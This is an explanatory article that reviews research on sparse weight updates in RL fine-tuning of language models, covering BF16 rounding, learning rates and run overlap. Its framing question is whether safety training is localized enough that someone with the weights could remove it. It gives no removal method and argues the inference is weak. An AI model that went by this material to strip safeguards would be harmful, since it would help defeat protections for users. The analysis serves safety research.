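# Sparse weight updates in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and whether they make safety training localized and removable

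## Fine-tuning, changed weights and what "localized" can mean

A large language model's behavior depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights by training the model on general text, then adjust them in shorter stages, called fine-tuning, that turn the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning scores the model's answers and makes higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both for safety training, which aims to make a model decline harmful requests and behave acceptably in general.

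RL seems to leave most of a model's weights at their old stored values, while SFT changes nearly all of them, as Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). If RL changes only a small part of the network, the safety behavior it teaches may be located in that part, where anyone with access to the weights could remove it. Whether this follows depends on several ideas that are easy to confuse.

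### Weights and the two kinds of training

Most weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer of the network takes in lists of numbers that represent the text so far, multiplies them by its matrices and passes the results on. At the end, the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $y$ gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer to prompt $x$. RL researchers call the distribution $\pi_\theta$ the model's policy.

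Training lowers a number called the loss. At each step an optimizer works out, for every weight, which direction would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way; the learning rate sets how far. For one example, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is an answer from a fixed data set. The loss falls as the model gives that answer more probability. The basic RL loss, in the form used by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, looks almost the same:

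$$L_{\text{RL}} = -A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here, though, the model has produced $y$ itself, and the extra factor $A$, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

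Two RL algorithms come up often, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO tracks the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability when the model produced it, and stops pushing once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction. It usually estimates the expected score with an additional network. GRPO drops that network and samples several answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the good answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

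Direct preference optimization (DPO) works differently. It learns from fixed pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Divide an answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that usually dates from the start of training, and call the logarithm of that ratio $g(y)$. The loss for one pair is then

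$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big).$$

$\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Standard DPO doesn't sample from the model during training or use a separate reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists DPO as "Not an RL algorithm". Mukherjee and colleagues count it as one, along with ORPO, KTO and SimPO, which also learn from fixed data. Four of their seven "RL algorithms" therefore never sample from the model during training, so the study's claims about "RL" cover more than PPO and GRPO.

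Data is on-policy when it comes from the current version of the model being trained, but people use the term loosely. Lambert notes that work on preference tuning often applies it to answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and that even PPO commonly takes one to four steps on a batch before sampling a new one. Mukherjee and colleagues use a wider term, "in-distribution", for any data close to what the model would currently write. A developer can get such data without sampling during training, for instance by first running SFT on the answers that a later DPO stage will use. This matters when comparing RL with SFT, because the two usually differ in the source of the answers as well as in the loss.

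To measure how far training has moved a model's answers, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If one model declines a certain request 90% of the time and another declines it 50% of the time, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.37 from the first model to the second and 0.51 from the second to the first. Many RL recipes subtract a multiple of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward to keep the model near its starting point, though developers of reasoning models often omit this penalty. KL divergence compares models' outputs, so it can be large after a change to a few weights or tiny after a change to all of them.

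### Sparsity and rank

Let $\theta^0$ be the weights before a stage of training and $\theta^1$ the weights after it. The difference $\theta^1 - \theta^0$ is the weight update. With $n$ weights in total, Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. A sparsity of 0.9 means that 90% of the weights have the same value at both ends. A weight that moved during training and came back counts as unchanged. The model itself need not be sparse at all: adding a sparse update to a network full of non-zero weights gives another network full of non-zero weights.

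The rank of an update is the number of independent directions that a matrix of changes spans. Sparsity and rank can come apart completely, as two possible updates to a 3-by-3 weight matrix show:

$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The update $\Delta_1$ changes three of the nine weights, so its sparsity is 67%, yet it has the full rank of 3. Every non-zero input to this matrix now produces a different output. The update $\Delta_2$ changes all nine weights, so its sparsity is zero, but its rows are identical, so its rank is 1. Any input whose three numbers add up to zero still produces the same output as before. Judged by the inputs affected, $\Delta_1$ is therefore less confined than $\Delta_2$, even though it changes fewer weights.

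### What counts as unchanged

Counting changed weights sounds trivial, but computers store weights with limited precision. The usual format for language models is BF16, which uses 16 bits and keeps about three significant decimal digits. The distance between neighboring storable values grows with the size of the number. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{gap}(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}.$$

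The gap between neighboring representable values is the largest power of two that does not exceed the weight's size, divided by 128. At 1024 the gap is 8. At 0.01, a common size for a language model's weights, it is about 0.00006, and at 0.000001 it is about 0.0000000075.

Rounding a weight to the nearest storable value erases any change smaller than half the gap between neighboring values. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calculates that in BF16 a change smaller than 1/512 of the weight's size always vanishes, and one between 1/512 and 1/256 may vanish, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two. For example, adding 0.00001 to a BF16 weight larger than about 0.004 does nothing.

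Many training programs avoid losing these small changes for good by also keeping a more precise copy of the weights in a 32-bit format (FP32). Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that the optimizer updates this master copy, and the program rounds it to BF16 each time it runs the model. Small changes can add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. So a weight that looks unchanged in a published BF16 file may have received thousands of small updates whose sum was too small to reach the next value BF16 can store.

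Studies also differ in how they decide that two values are equal. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two BF16 values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance makes little sense when the gap between adjacent BF16 values varies with the size of the weight. In their example, 0.000001 and 0.000002 pass as equal, although 134 gaps separate them. When both values are stored in BF16, the fixed tolerance misses some changes to weights smaller than about 0.002 but never counts an unchanged weight as changed, so it can only make an update look sparser than it is. Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which for BF16 is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical.

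Miahi and Belilovsky also count a weight as unchanged only if its bits are identical, but they mostly compare one training step with the next, while the other two studies compare the start of a training stage with its end. The two kinds of sparsity figure are not interchangeable. For example, if a different 1% of the weights changed at every step, each step would be 99% sparse, but every weight would have changed after 100 steps.

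### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The number of changed weights and the rank of the change both describe the outcome of training, whereas trainable degrees of freedom count the numbers that training can adjust independently. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, even if most end up where they started. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that uses less memory, trains only two thin matrices, whose product is the update to a full weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 LoRA update has 8,192 trainable numbers but can change all 16.8 million weights. A training run can therefore have very few degrees of freedom and an update sparsity near zero.

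A behavior is causally localized when intervening on a small, identified set of weights switches it on or off and leaves other behavior largely intact. Counting the changed weights cannot establish this, because counting involves no intervention.

A toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs $b \times a \times x$ for an input $x$. Before training, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the output is always zero. Training changes only $a$, setting it to 1, and the network now outputs its input unchanged. This new behavior depends on both weights, and setting either one to zero removes it. In a real model, the changed weights also work together with unchanged ones, so identifying the weights that training changed does not identify all the weights the behavior needs.

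Resetting all the changed weights to their old values removes the safety behavior, but this is little evidence that the behavior is localized, because the reset restores the earlier model and works equally well after a dense update. It also removes everything else the model learned in that stage of training. It is harder to determine whether some part of the update produces the safety behavior and little else. An update with 90% sparsity still changes 800 million weights in a model with 8 billion, so many behaviors could overlap in the changed weights.

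### The inference, step by step

The argument that RL makes safety training localized and removable has four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. *RL fine-tuning changes few weights.* Comparing stored weights before and after training tests this directly. To credit the result to RL, researchers also need SFT runs with the same number format, learning rate and number of steps, since small steps and coarse rounding could produce a low count under any loss.
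2. *So the learned behavior resides in those few weights.* Here researchers have to intervene. They can freeze all the other weights and train again, or copy only part of the update into the original model and see whether the behavior appears. Random sets of weights of the same size make a necessary control: if they serve just as well, the location of the changes means little.
3. *So someone can remove the behavior selectively.* Testing this takes an attempt at removal that measures the target behavior and the model's other abilities together. To show that RL makes removal easier, the same attempt must also target a similar behavior that SFT taught.
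4. *Safety training by RL shares all this.* This calls for the same measurements on models trained to decline harmful requests. Results from other tasks may not carry over, and much of the counting concerns other tasks. Miahi and Belilovsky trained their models on mathematics problems, and the RL models that Zhu and colleagues examined learned mostly from mathematics and code.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest something weaker than this argument, that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it updates fewer weights. This is still a causal claim, and counting the updated weights can't settle it. Training on answers the model already tends to give, for example, might both keep the number of changed weights low and preserve the model's abilities.

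The argument seems weakest between the first step and the second, where it infers what the behavior depends on from where the weights changed. But the conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. A little further fine-tuning might remove a safety behavior even if it is spread across every layer, while a behavior confined to a few weights might be hard to remove because the model also uses those weights for ordinary tasks. Removability therefore needs to be tested separately, however many weights changed.

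## What comparisons of released models show

The claim that RL changes few weights is based on publicly available model files. Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights, after each stage of training. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives the weight update for that stage. This takes little compute, even for models that almost nobody could afford to train. The drawback is that the developers chose the data, learning rate and number of steps, usually for reasons unrelated to comparing RL and SFT.

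### The first counts

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten pairs of checkpoints from before and after RL, a term they use broadly to include preference methods, and found 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. The lowest figure was for DeepSeek-Math 7B, trained with GRPO, and the highest was for Eurus 7B, trained with KTO. They also compared three pairs from before and after SFT (two sizes of the Tulu 3 chat model and the mathematics model Eurus-2) and found only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

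The study's most interesting case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, with no SFT stage, for about 8,000 steps. Even so, 86.0% of the weights count as unchanged under the study's tolerance of 0.00001. A sparse update therefore requires neither a preceding SFT stage nor a short run.

The lower bound of 68.5% holds only for the ten models in the main comparison. An appendix to the same study lists 53.2% for another model, a version of Mistral 7B trained with ORPO.

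Balashov (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, is probably a restatement of the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, not a replication, so it is best treated as adding no evidence. It covers the same seven algorithms and largely the same models. Its average update ranks match those in the earlier study to a tenth of a percentage point, and so do all 22 test scores that it gives for a retraining experiment. Separate training runs would not agree that closely. It also gives some sparsity figures for the wrong model. It reports 68.5% and 95.2% for two stages of Eurus-2, but the earlier study reports these figures for DeepSeek-Math 7B and Tulu 3 70B.

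### A stricter test of equality

Zhu and colleagues made new measurements, mostly on newer models, and counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits were identical. They found 36.3% to 91.7% of weights unchanged across twelve RL stages, against 0.6% to 18.8% across three SFT stages. The difference between RL and SFT therefore remains under a stricter test, though it is smaller than the first study suggested. The sparsest SFT model and the least sparse RL model differ by only about a factor of two, although Zhu and colleagues describe RL's sparsity as an order of magnitude higher.

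In one useful comparison, two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on mathematics, one with SFT and the other with RL, and reached similar mathematical ability. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged. At least the starting model and the subject matter can't explain this difference, since both copies shared them.

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the equality test. Two RL models, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, were trained by GRPO from the same starting model with 1.5 billion weights, the first on mathematics and the second on programming. Using a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found 77.4% of DeepScaleR's weights and 70.3% of DeepCoder's unchanged. The exact test gives 53.8% and 45.5%, which are 24 to 25 percentage points lower.

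The gap comes from weights smaller than about 0.002, where BF16 can store changes smaller than the fixed tolerance. A weight near 0.0001, for example, can move by 20 storable values, or nearly a tenth of its own size, and still be counted as unchanged. A language model has many weights this small.

Mukherjee and colleagues give the same warning in their appendix. They repeated their counts with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is exact for all but the tiniest weights. The table shows these results beside the original ones. Its last two rows combine the fixed-tolerance figures from Wu and colleagues with the exact figures from Zhu and colleagues.

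| Model | Method | Unchanged, fixed tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B (from an SFT model) | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B (ORPO alpha) | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
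| DeepScaleR 1.5B | GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The error ranges from less than half a percentage point for DeepSeek-Math to almost 29 points for the SimPO model, so no single correction can fix the older figures. It also changes the models' ranking. Eurus 7B has the sparsest update under the fixed tolerance, but Tulu 3 70B's update is much sparser than Eurus 7B's under the nearly exact test. RL changed almost half of Math-Shepherd's weights, which is too many to call a small subnetwork.

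The loose test probably distorts SFT figures less, since SFT tends to make larger changes. Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both report 2.8% for the SFT stage that produced the starting point of DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. If the two teams measured this separately, the loose test exaggerates the difference between RL and SFT as well as the sparsity of RL.

RL usually produces sparser updates than SFT, but Wu and colleagues found exceptions among both SFT and RL models. Under the fixed tolerance, MiniMath, an SFT model with the same starting point as DeepScaleR, kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while an RL model that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept only 46.5% unchanged.

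Model size doesn't clearly predict how sparse the updates are either. Mukherjee and colleagues observed that larger models within a family tend to have sparser updates, and the two Tulu models fit this pattern. The Qwen3 models that Zhu and colleagues examined don't follow it consistently. RL left 79.3% of weights unchanged in the model with 4 billion weights, about 80% at 8 billion, 68.3% at 14 billion and 91.7% at 30 billion. Different developers trained these models, so differences in training recipes may be hiding a real effect of size, but there is little evidence of one.

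### Where the changes lie

Mukherjee and colleagues looked at every layer and every type of matrix in a DPO model and in one that its developers trained with PRIME, an on-policy method that also estimates the value of intermediate steps. The changes were spread about evenly, so there is no obvious layer in which to start searching for the learned behavior, as there would be if RL had changed only the last few. Only the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between parts of the network, stayed almost entirely unchanged.

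This exception may have little to do with RL, since Wu and colleagues found that SFT also leaves normalization weights nearly untouched. These weights usually start training at 1, where neighboring BF16 values lie 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so rounding alone could hide most changes to them. SFT and RL differed more clearly in their effect on the output head, the final matrix that turns the network's results into scores for possible next tokens. SFT changed this matrix substantially, while RL changed it little.

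The number of changed weights can be similar across layers even when their effects differ, because a count treats a tiny change the same as a large one. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) measured the size of the changes in models that handle both images and text, using the square root of the sum of squared changes in each layer. Updates were largest in the middle third of the network, after both SFT and RL. It is unclear whether this holds for text-only models, but it's a good reason not to conclude from even counts that every layer contributes equally.

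The updates are also nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues report average ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in four models. They take this to mean that RL changes a small set of weights, but that these changes, unlike a LoRA update, can still span nearly the whole space available to each matrix.

These updates do have high rank, but that is unsurprising because scattered changes almost always produce a high-rank matrix. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing one weight in each row and each column, only 0.02% of the weights, is enough for full rank. Rank also counts a direction however little the update moves along it, so an update can have full rank and still be concentrated in a few directions. Li and colleagues therefore looked at singular values, which measure how much of an update lies along each of its independent directions. In the middle and late layers, these values fell off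 more steeply after RL than after SFT.

These comparisons reveal no obvious part of the model to target. RL changes some weights in nearly every matrix while leaving most unchanged, and none of the studies found a small block that contains the whole update.

### Is "RL" the right name for the cause?

Mukherjee and colleagues themselves doubted this and looked for cases that separate the training method from the source of the answers. In one case, rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each question, a filter keeps the good ones, and ordinary SFT trains the same model on them. Training on these answers left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, more than most of the RL runs did. RAFT++, which repeats the cycle of sampling and training, left 69.4% unchanged.

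DPO on unfamiliar answers, by contrast, changed most of the weights. It left only about 7% of Zephyr 7B's weights unchanged (6.8% in the study's text, 7.7% in a table). According to the study, Zephyr had no earlier SFT stage on the same data. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B, which was trained on answers closer to what it would already write. The study concludes that familiar data is a primary reason for sparse updates, since SFT can also produce them and a preference method can produce dense ones.

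The KL penalty, an explicit restraint on RL, seems to have very little effect on how many weights RL changes in these tests. Two GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO's updates are also sparse, even though it doesn't use a reference model.

The familiar-data explanation relies on SFT pushing less on tokens the model already gives a high probability, but this can't be the whole explanation, because weak pushes don't necessarily mean small updates. If a model gives the next token in an example a probability of 0.95, SFT pushes that token's raw score up with a strength of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, compared with 0.8 when the probability is 0.2. However, AdamW, the usual optimizer, takes relatively larger steps for weights whose recent gradients have been small. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) suggests that this rescaling lets through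 changes that rounding would otherwise erase.

A bigger problem is that the contrast cases differ in much more than familiarity. Different developers built Zephyr and Tulu, with different starting models and settings. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) collected the learning rates behind the original comparison and found a median of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the SFT checkpoints and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the RL and preference checkpoints, so SFT was typically taking steps ten times as large.

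Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL is sensitive to large steps, and their GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Developers who use RL therefore more or less have to use learning rates at which few weights change, so the pattern is not an accident of the sample. "RL leaves most weights unchanged" could be a fair description of RL as people practice it, even if the RL loss itself does not contribute to the sparsity.

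Piskorz and colleagues tested whether the source of the answers affects sparsity, using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either the student or the teacher can write the answers used for this matching, while the rest of the training stays the same. They trained students with 1 billion weights for 150 steps. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 85.3% to 89.6% of the weights stayed within 0.000001 of their old values. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 51.9% to 60.0% did. The source of the answers made much less difference than the learning rate, and teacher-written answers led to updates at least as sparse as student-written ones in every matched comparison.

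That is strong evidence against the idea that on-policy data produces sparsity by itself. But it doesn't quite refute Mukherjee and colleagues, whose broader claim is about data familiar to the model. The teacher and student came from the same model family, so the teacher's answers may have been fairly familiar to the student. A test using human-written answers, at equal learning rates, would be more decisive.

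The learning rate can't explain everything either. The lower rate in the distillation experiment was still twice the median for the published SFT models, yet it left far more weights unchanged than the 6% to 15% in those models. The small number of steps, 150, is probably part of the reason. In a PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed through 21 checkpoints, sparsity fell with training and then leveled off near 80%. About 20% of the weights ended up changed, 8% moved and came back, and 72% never visibly moved. The last group would also include any weight that moved and returned between two checkpoints.

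Longer runs from a common starting point suggest that the share of unchanged weights can fall further. ProRL's developers started from the same model as DeepScaleR and DeepCoder and trained it for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of subjects. Zhu and colleagues' exact count found that 38.4% of the weights were unchanged in ProRL and 36.3% in its second version, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% in three other GRPO models from the same start. A long run doesn't always change this many weights, since 86% were unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after about 8,000 steps. But that model was much larger and used a different recipe, and nobody has separated these factors.

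Small training choices also affect how many weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO themselves on the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, with batches of 32 examples, 63.3% of the weights counted as unchanged. The figure for the released DPO model, which was trained from the same starting point with the same method, is 81.4%. Since two DPO runs can differ by 18 points, a similar difference between DPO and GRPO is weak evidence that the choice of algorithm caused it.

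RL runs tend to combine familiar data, low learning rates and short training, so comparing published checkpoints can't show how much each contributes to sparsity. The label "RL" is therefore a poor guide to how sparse a safety-training update will be. Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered refusals might produce a sparse update without any RL, while using DPO on unfamiliar answers might change nearly all the weights.

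### Do separate runs change the same weights?

It would be a stronger hint of localization if RL changed the same weights in different runs. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by running DPO twice from the same model with different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. If the positions were random, that overlap would have been 36.7%.

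The overlap still exceeded chance when they changed more than the seed. They ran DPO once on general preference data and once on mathematics data, and the mathematics run changed fewer weights. Of the weights that changed in the mathematics run, 67.1% also changed in the general run, against 36.7% expected by chance. Of those that changed in the general run, 26.7% also changed in the mathematics run, against 14.6% by chance. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME model trained from the same starting model, so that seed, data and algorithm all differed. The overlaps were 59.1% and 33.2%, depending on the direction, against 23.0% and 12.9% by chance.

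Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that all started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but differed in data and algorithm. They used the Jaccard overlap, which for two sets of changed positions $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In the thirteenth block of the network, the average overlap ranged from 0.552 to 0.597 across seven types of matrix, compared with chance levels of 0.373 to 0.467. For the matrix that computes attention queries, the overlap was 0.580, compared with 0.430 by chance. If the two sets are equally large, they share about 73% of their positions, compared with 60% by chance. The excess is clear but modest, partly because these runs changed so many weights that a large overlap was inevitable.

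Both teams calculated the overlap expected by chance as if every weight in the matrix were equally likely to change, which is very doubtful. A small weight needs only a small update to reach the next BF16 value, and Zhu and colleagues themselves found that RL's visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance would predict. Runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights, so their visible changes would overlap more than those calculations predict even if RL applied random updates to every weight.

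An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that half the weights are small and change with a probability of 60%, while the other half are large and change with a probability of 13.4%. Overall, 36.7% of the weights change, as in the runs with different seeds. If two runs are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.134^2}{0.367} \approx 51.5\%.$$

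Weight size alone would then account for more than half of the excess over 36.7%, though the real probabilities could be more or less uneven. A better baseline would draw random positions with the same mix of weight sizes as the real changes. This would very likely shrink the excess, but it's much harder to guess whether any would remain. The fixed tolerance also complicates the first study, because it hides some changes to the smallest weights in both runs.

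Zhu and colleagues also found some evidence of structure beyond the overlap figures. The positions that changed in most of their five runs form bands along rows or columns of the matrices. In a separate training run, bands were visible by step 240 and were still in the same places at step 1,200. Random updates to equally sized weights wouldn't produce bands, but they might if some rows happened to contain smaller weights, so this finding also needs to be compared with the size-matched baseline.

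Two runs whose updates overlap perfectly may still have learned different things in those weights. Wu and colleagues compared the direction of the updates in two pairs of RL models, each pair with a common starting point. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles, was close to 0 in nearly every layer. Two runs can change exactly the same weights and still score 0, for example if they make changes of equal size but push half of the weights in opposite directions. The shared positions may therefore indicate which weights RL can visibly move in a given model, but they are very little evidence of what a particular run stored there.

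## What number formats and learning rates contribute

Published checkpoints contain only the weights from the start and end of a training stage. A weight that looks unchanged may have received no updates, updates that cancelled out, or a net update too small to register in BF16. Researchers can tell these cases apart by logging gradients and weights during training. Their measurements suggest that nearly every weight receives an update at nearly every step, and that rounding hides most of the changes.

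### From a gradient to a stored weight

Each training step starts with a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The usual optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, don't apply the gradient $g_t$ directly. They keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

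Leaving aside AdamW's weight decay, the weight then moves by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the hats mark that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction has a size of almost exactly 1 and the weight moves by $\eta$, whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.00001. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its positive and negative values cancel in $\hat m_t$ but not in $\hat v_t$, so the steps become much smaller. Steps can also exceed $\eta$, but Miahi and Belilovsky prove a ceiling of $10\eta$ for Adam's default settings and about $1.4\eta$ for the settings that many language-model developers use. A sequence of gradients designed to produce a large step, with 100,000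 near-zero values followed by large ones, reached only $6.57\eta$.

The program adds this step to the 32-bit master copy and rounds the result to BF16. When a run starts from a BF16 checkpoint, every weight begins exactly on a BF16 value. *Draw Once* (2026) points out that the weight must then move half the gap to a neighboring value before its rounded value changes.

Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.000122 apart, so a weight must move about 0.000061 before it rounds to a new value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, 20 full-size steps in the same direction move it 0.00006, and it still rounds to its old value. The next step takes it past the midpoint, and the BF16 value changes by the full 0.000122. For a weight near 0.0005, the gap is only 0.0000038, so one step is enough.

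The table shows the same calculation for other learning rates. The lowest rate is the median that Piskorz and colleagues found for published RL or preference checkpoints, and the highest is the median they found for SFT checkpoints.

| Learning rate | Steps to change a weight near 0.02 | Steps to change a weight near 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 (median for RL and preference methods) | 123 | 4 |
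| 0.000003 (the worked example) | 21 | 1 |
| 0.000005 (median for SFT) | 13 | 1 |

Over 100 such steps, the lowest learning rate never changes the larger weight's BF16 value, while the highest can move it by four values. This calculation does not depend on the loss function, so the tenfold difference in learning rate alone could produce a large difference in sparsity between SFT and RL.

Without the master copy, a weight near 0.02 would never change at a learning rate of 0.000003, even after a million full-size steps in one direction. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* cites a case in which 77% to 98% of the weights stored in BF16 never changed during full fine-tuning of small language models. The paper lists this case separately from its RL examples.

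### Counting changes inside RL runs

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems using GRPO and a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights kept the same value from one step to the next. Even at the steps that changed the most weights, more than 98% stayed the same. In a separate run with a 32-bit master copy of the weights, more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights stayed the same between steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

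The size of the weights explains most of this. A full-size step usually can't change the BF16 value of a weight larger than about $256\eta$, which is 0.00077 at this learning rate. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger than that.

Weight size can't fully explain the sparsity, because small steps add up in the master copy. The run with a master copy used a Qwen model whose median weight is about 0.018. Steps of size $\eta$ in one direction would change the BF16 value of such a weight about once every 41 steps, or 2.5% of the time, but fewer than 0.6% of the weights changed at a typical step. The steps must therefore largely cancel or be much smaller than $\eta$.

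The share of weights left unchanged at each step varied with the learning rate as the rounding explanation predicts. In the main runs, that share fell from nearly 100% to about 98% as the learning rate rose from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps. It then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% while the rate stayed constant, which Miahi and Belilovsky attribute to Adam's running averages settling. Higher learning rates changed more weights, but training became unstable above about 0.000005. The age of the training answers made little difference. Even when the trainer generated new answers only once every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the weights stayed unchanged from one step to the next.

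Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the number format creates the sparsity in *SparseRL-Sync*. They counted weight changes in several formats during a GRPO run on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, comparing the weights before and after each update of the copy that generates answers.

| Number format | Weights unchanged per update |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit master copy) | 0.54% |
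| FP16 (16-bit, finer steps than BF16) | 97.57% |
| BF16 | 99.39% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 99.93% |

Almost every weight changed in the 32-bit copy, while almost none did in BF16. Four other RL setups on the same model showed nearly the same contrast. Hu and colleagues also found that each update in BF16 left at least 98% of weights unchanged in models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

A coarser number format can exaggerate a tiny weight change as well as hide it. *Draw Once* found that when BF16 checkpoints were converted to one 8-bit format, about 6.2% of the matrix weights fell exactly halfway between two storable values. An arbitrarily small change in the right direction can shift such a weight's rounded value by the full gap between the two.

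### Did most weights receive no gradient?

Mukherjee and colleagues call the roughly 70% of weights that never visibly moved in their PRIME run "untouched", which implies that they received no gradient. The saved weights alone can't show that, and the gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky logged suggest that such weights usually do receive one. Zhu and colleagues also reject the idea that zero gradients cause the sparsity, because raising the learning rate made most of it disappear. The learning rate only scales each step, so raising it would not move a weight whose gradient was zero.

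This evidence comes from other runs, mostly with GRPO, so it doesn't rule out zero gradients in the PRIME run. But Miahi and Belilovsky found dense gradients across several model families, learning rates and training setups, so the gradients in the PRIME run were probably dense too.

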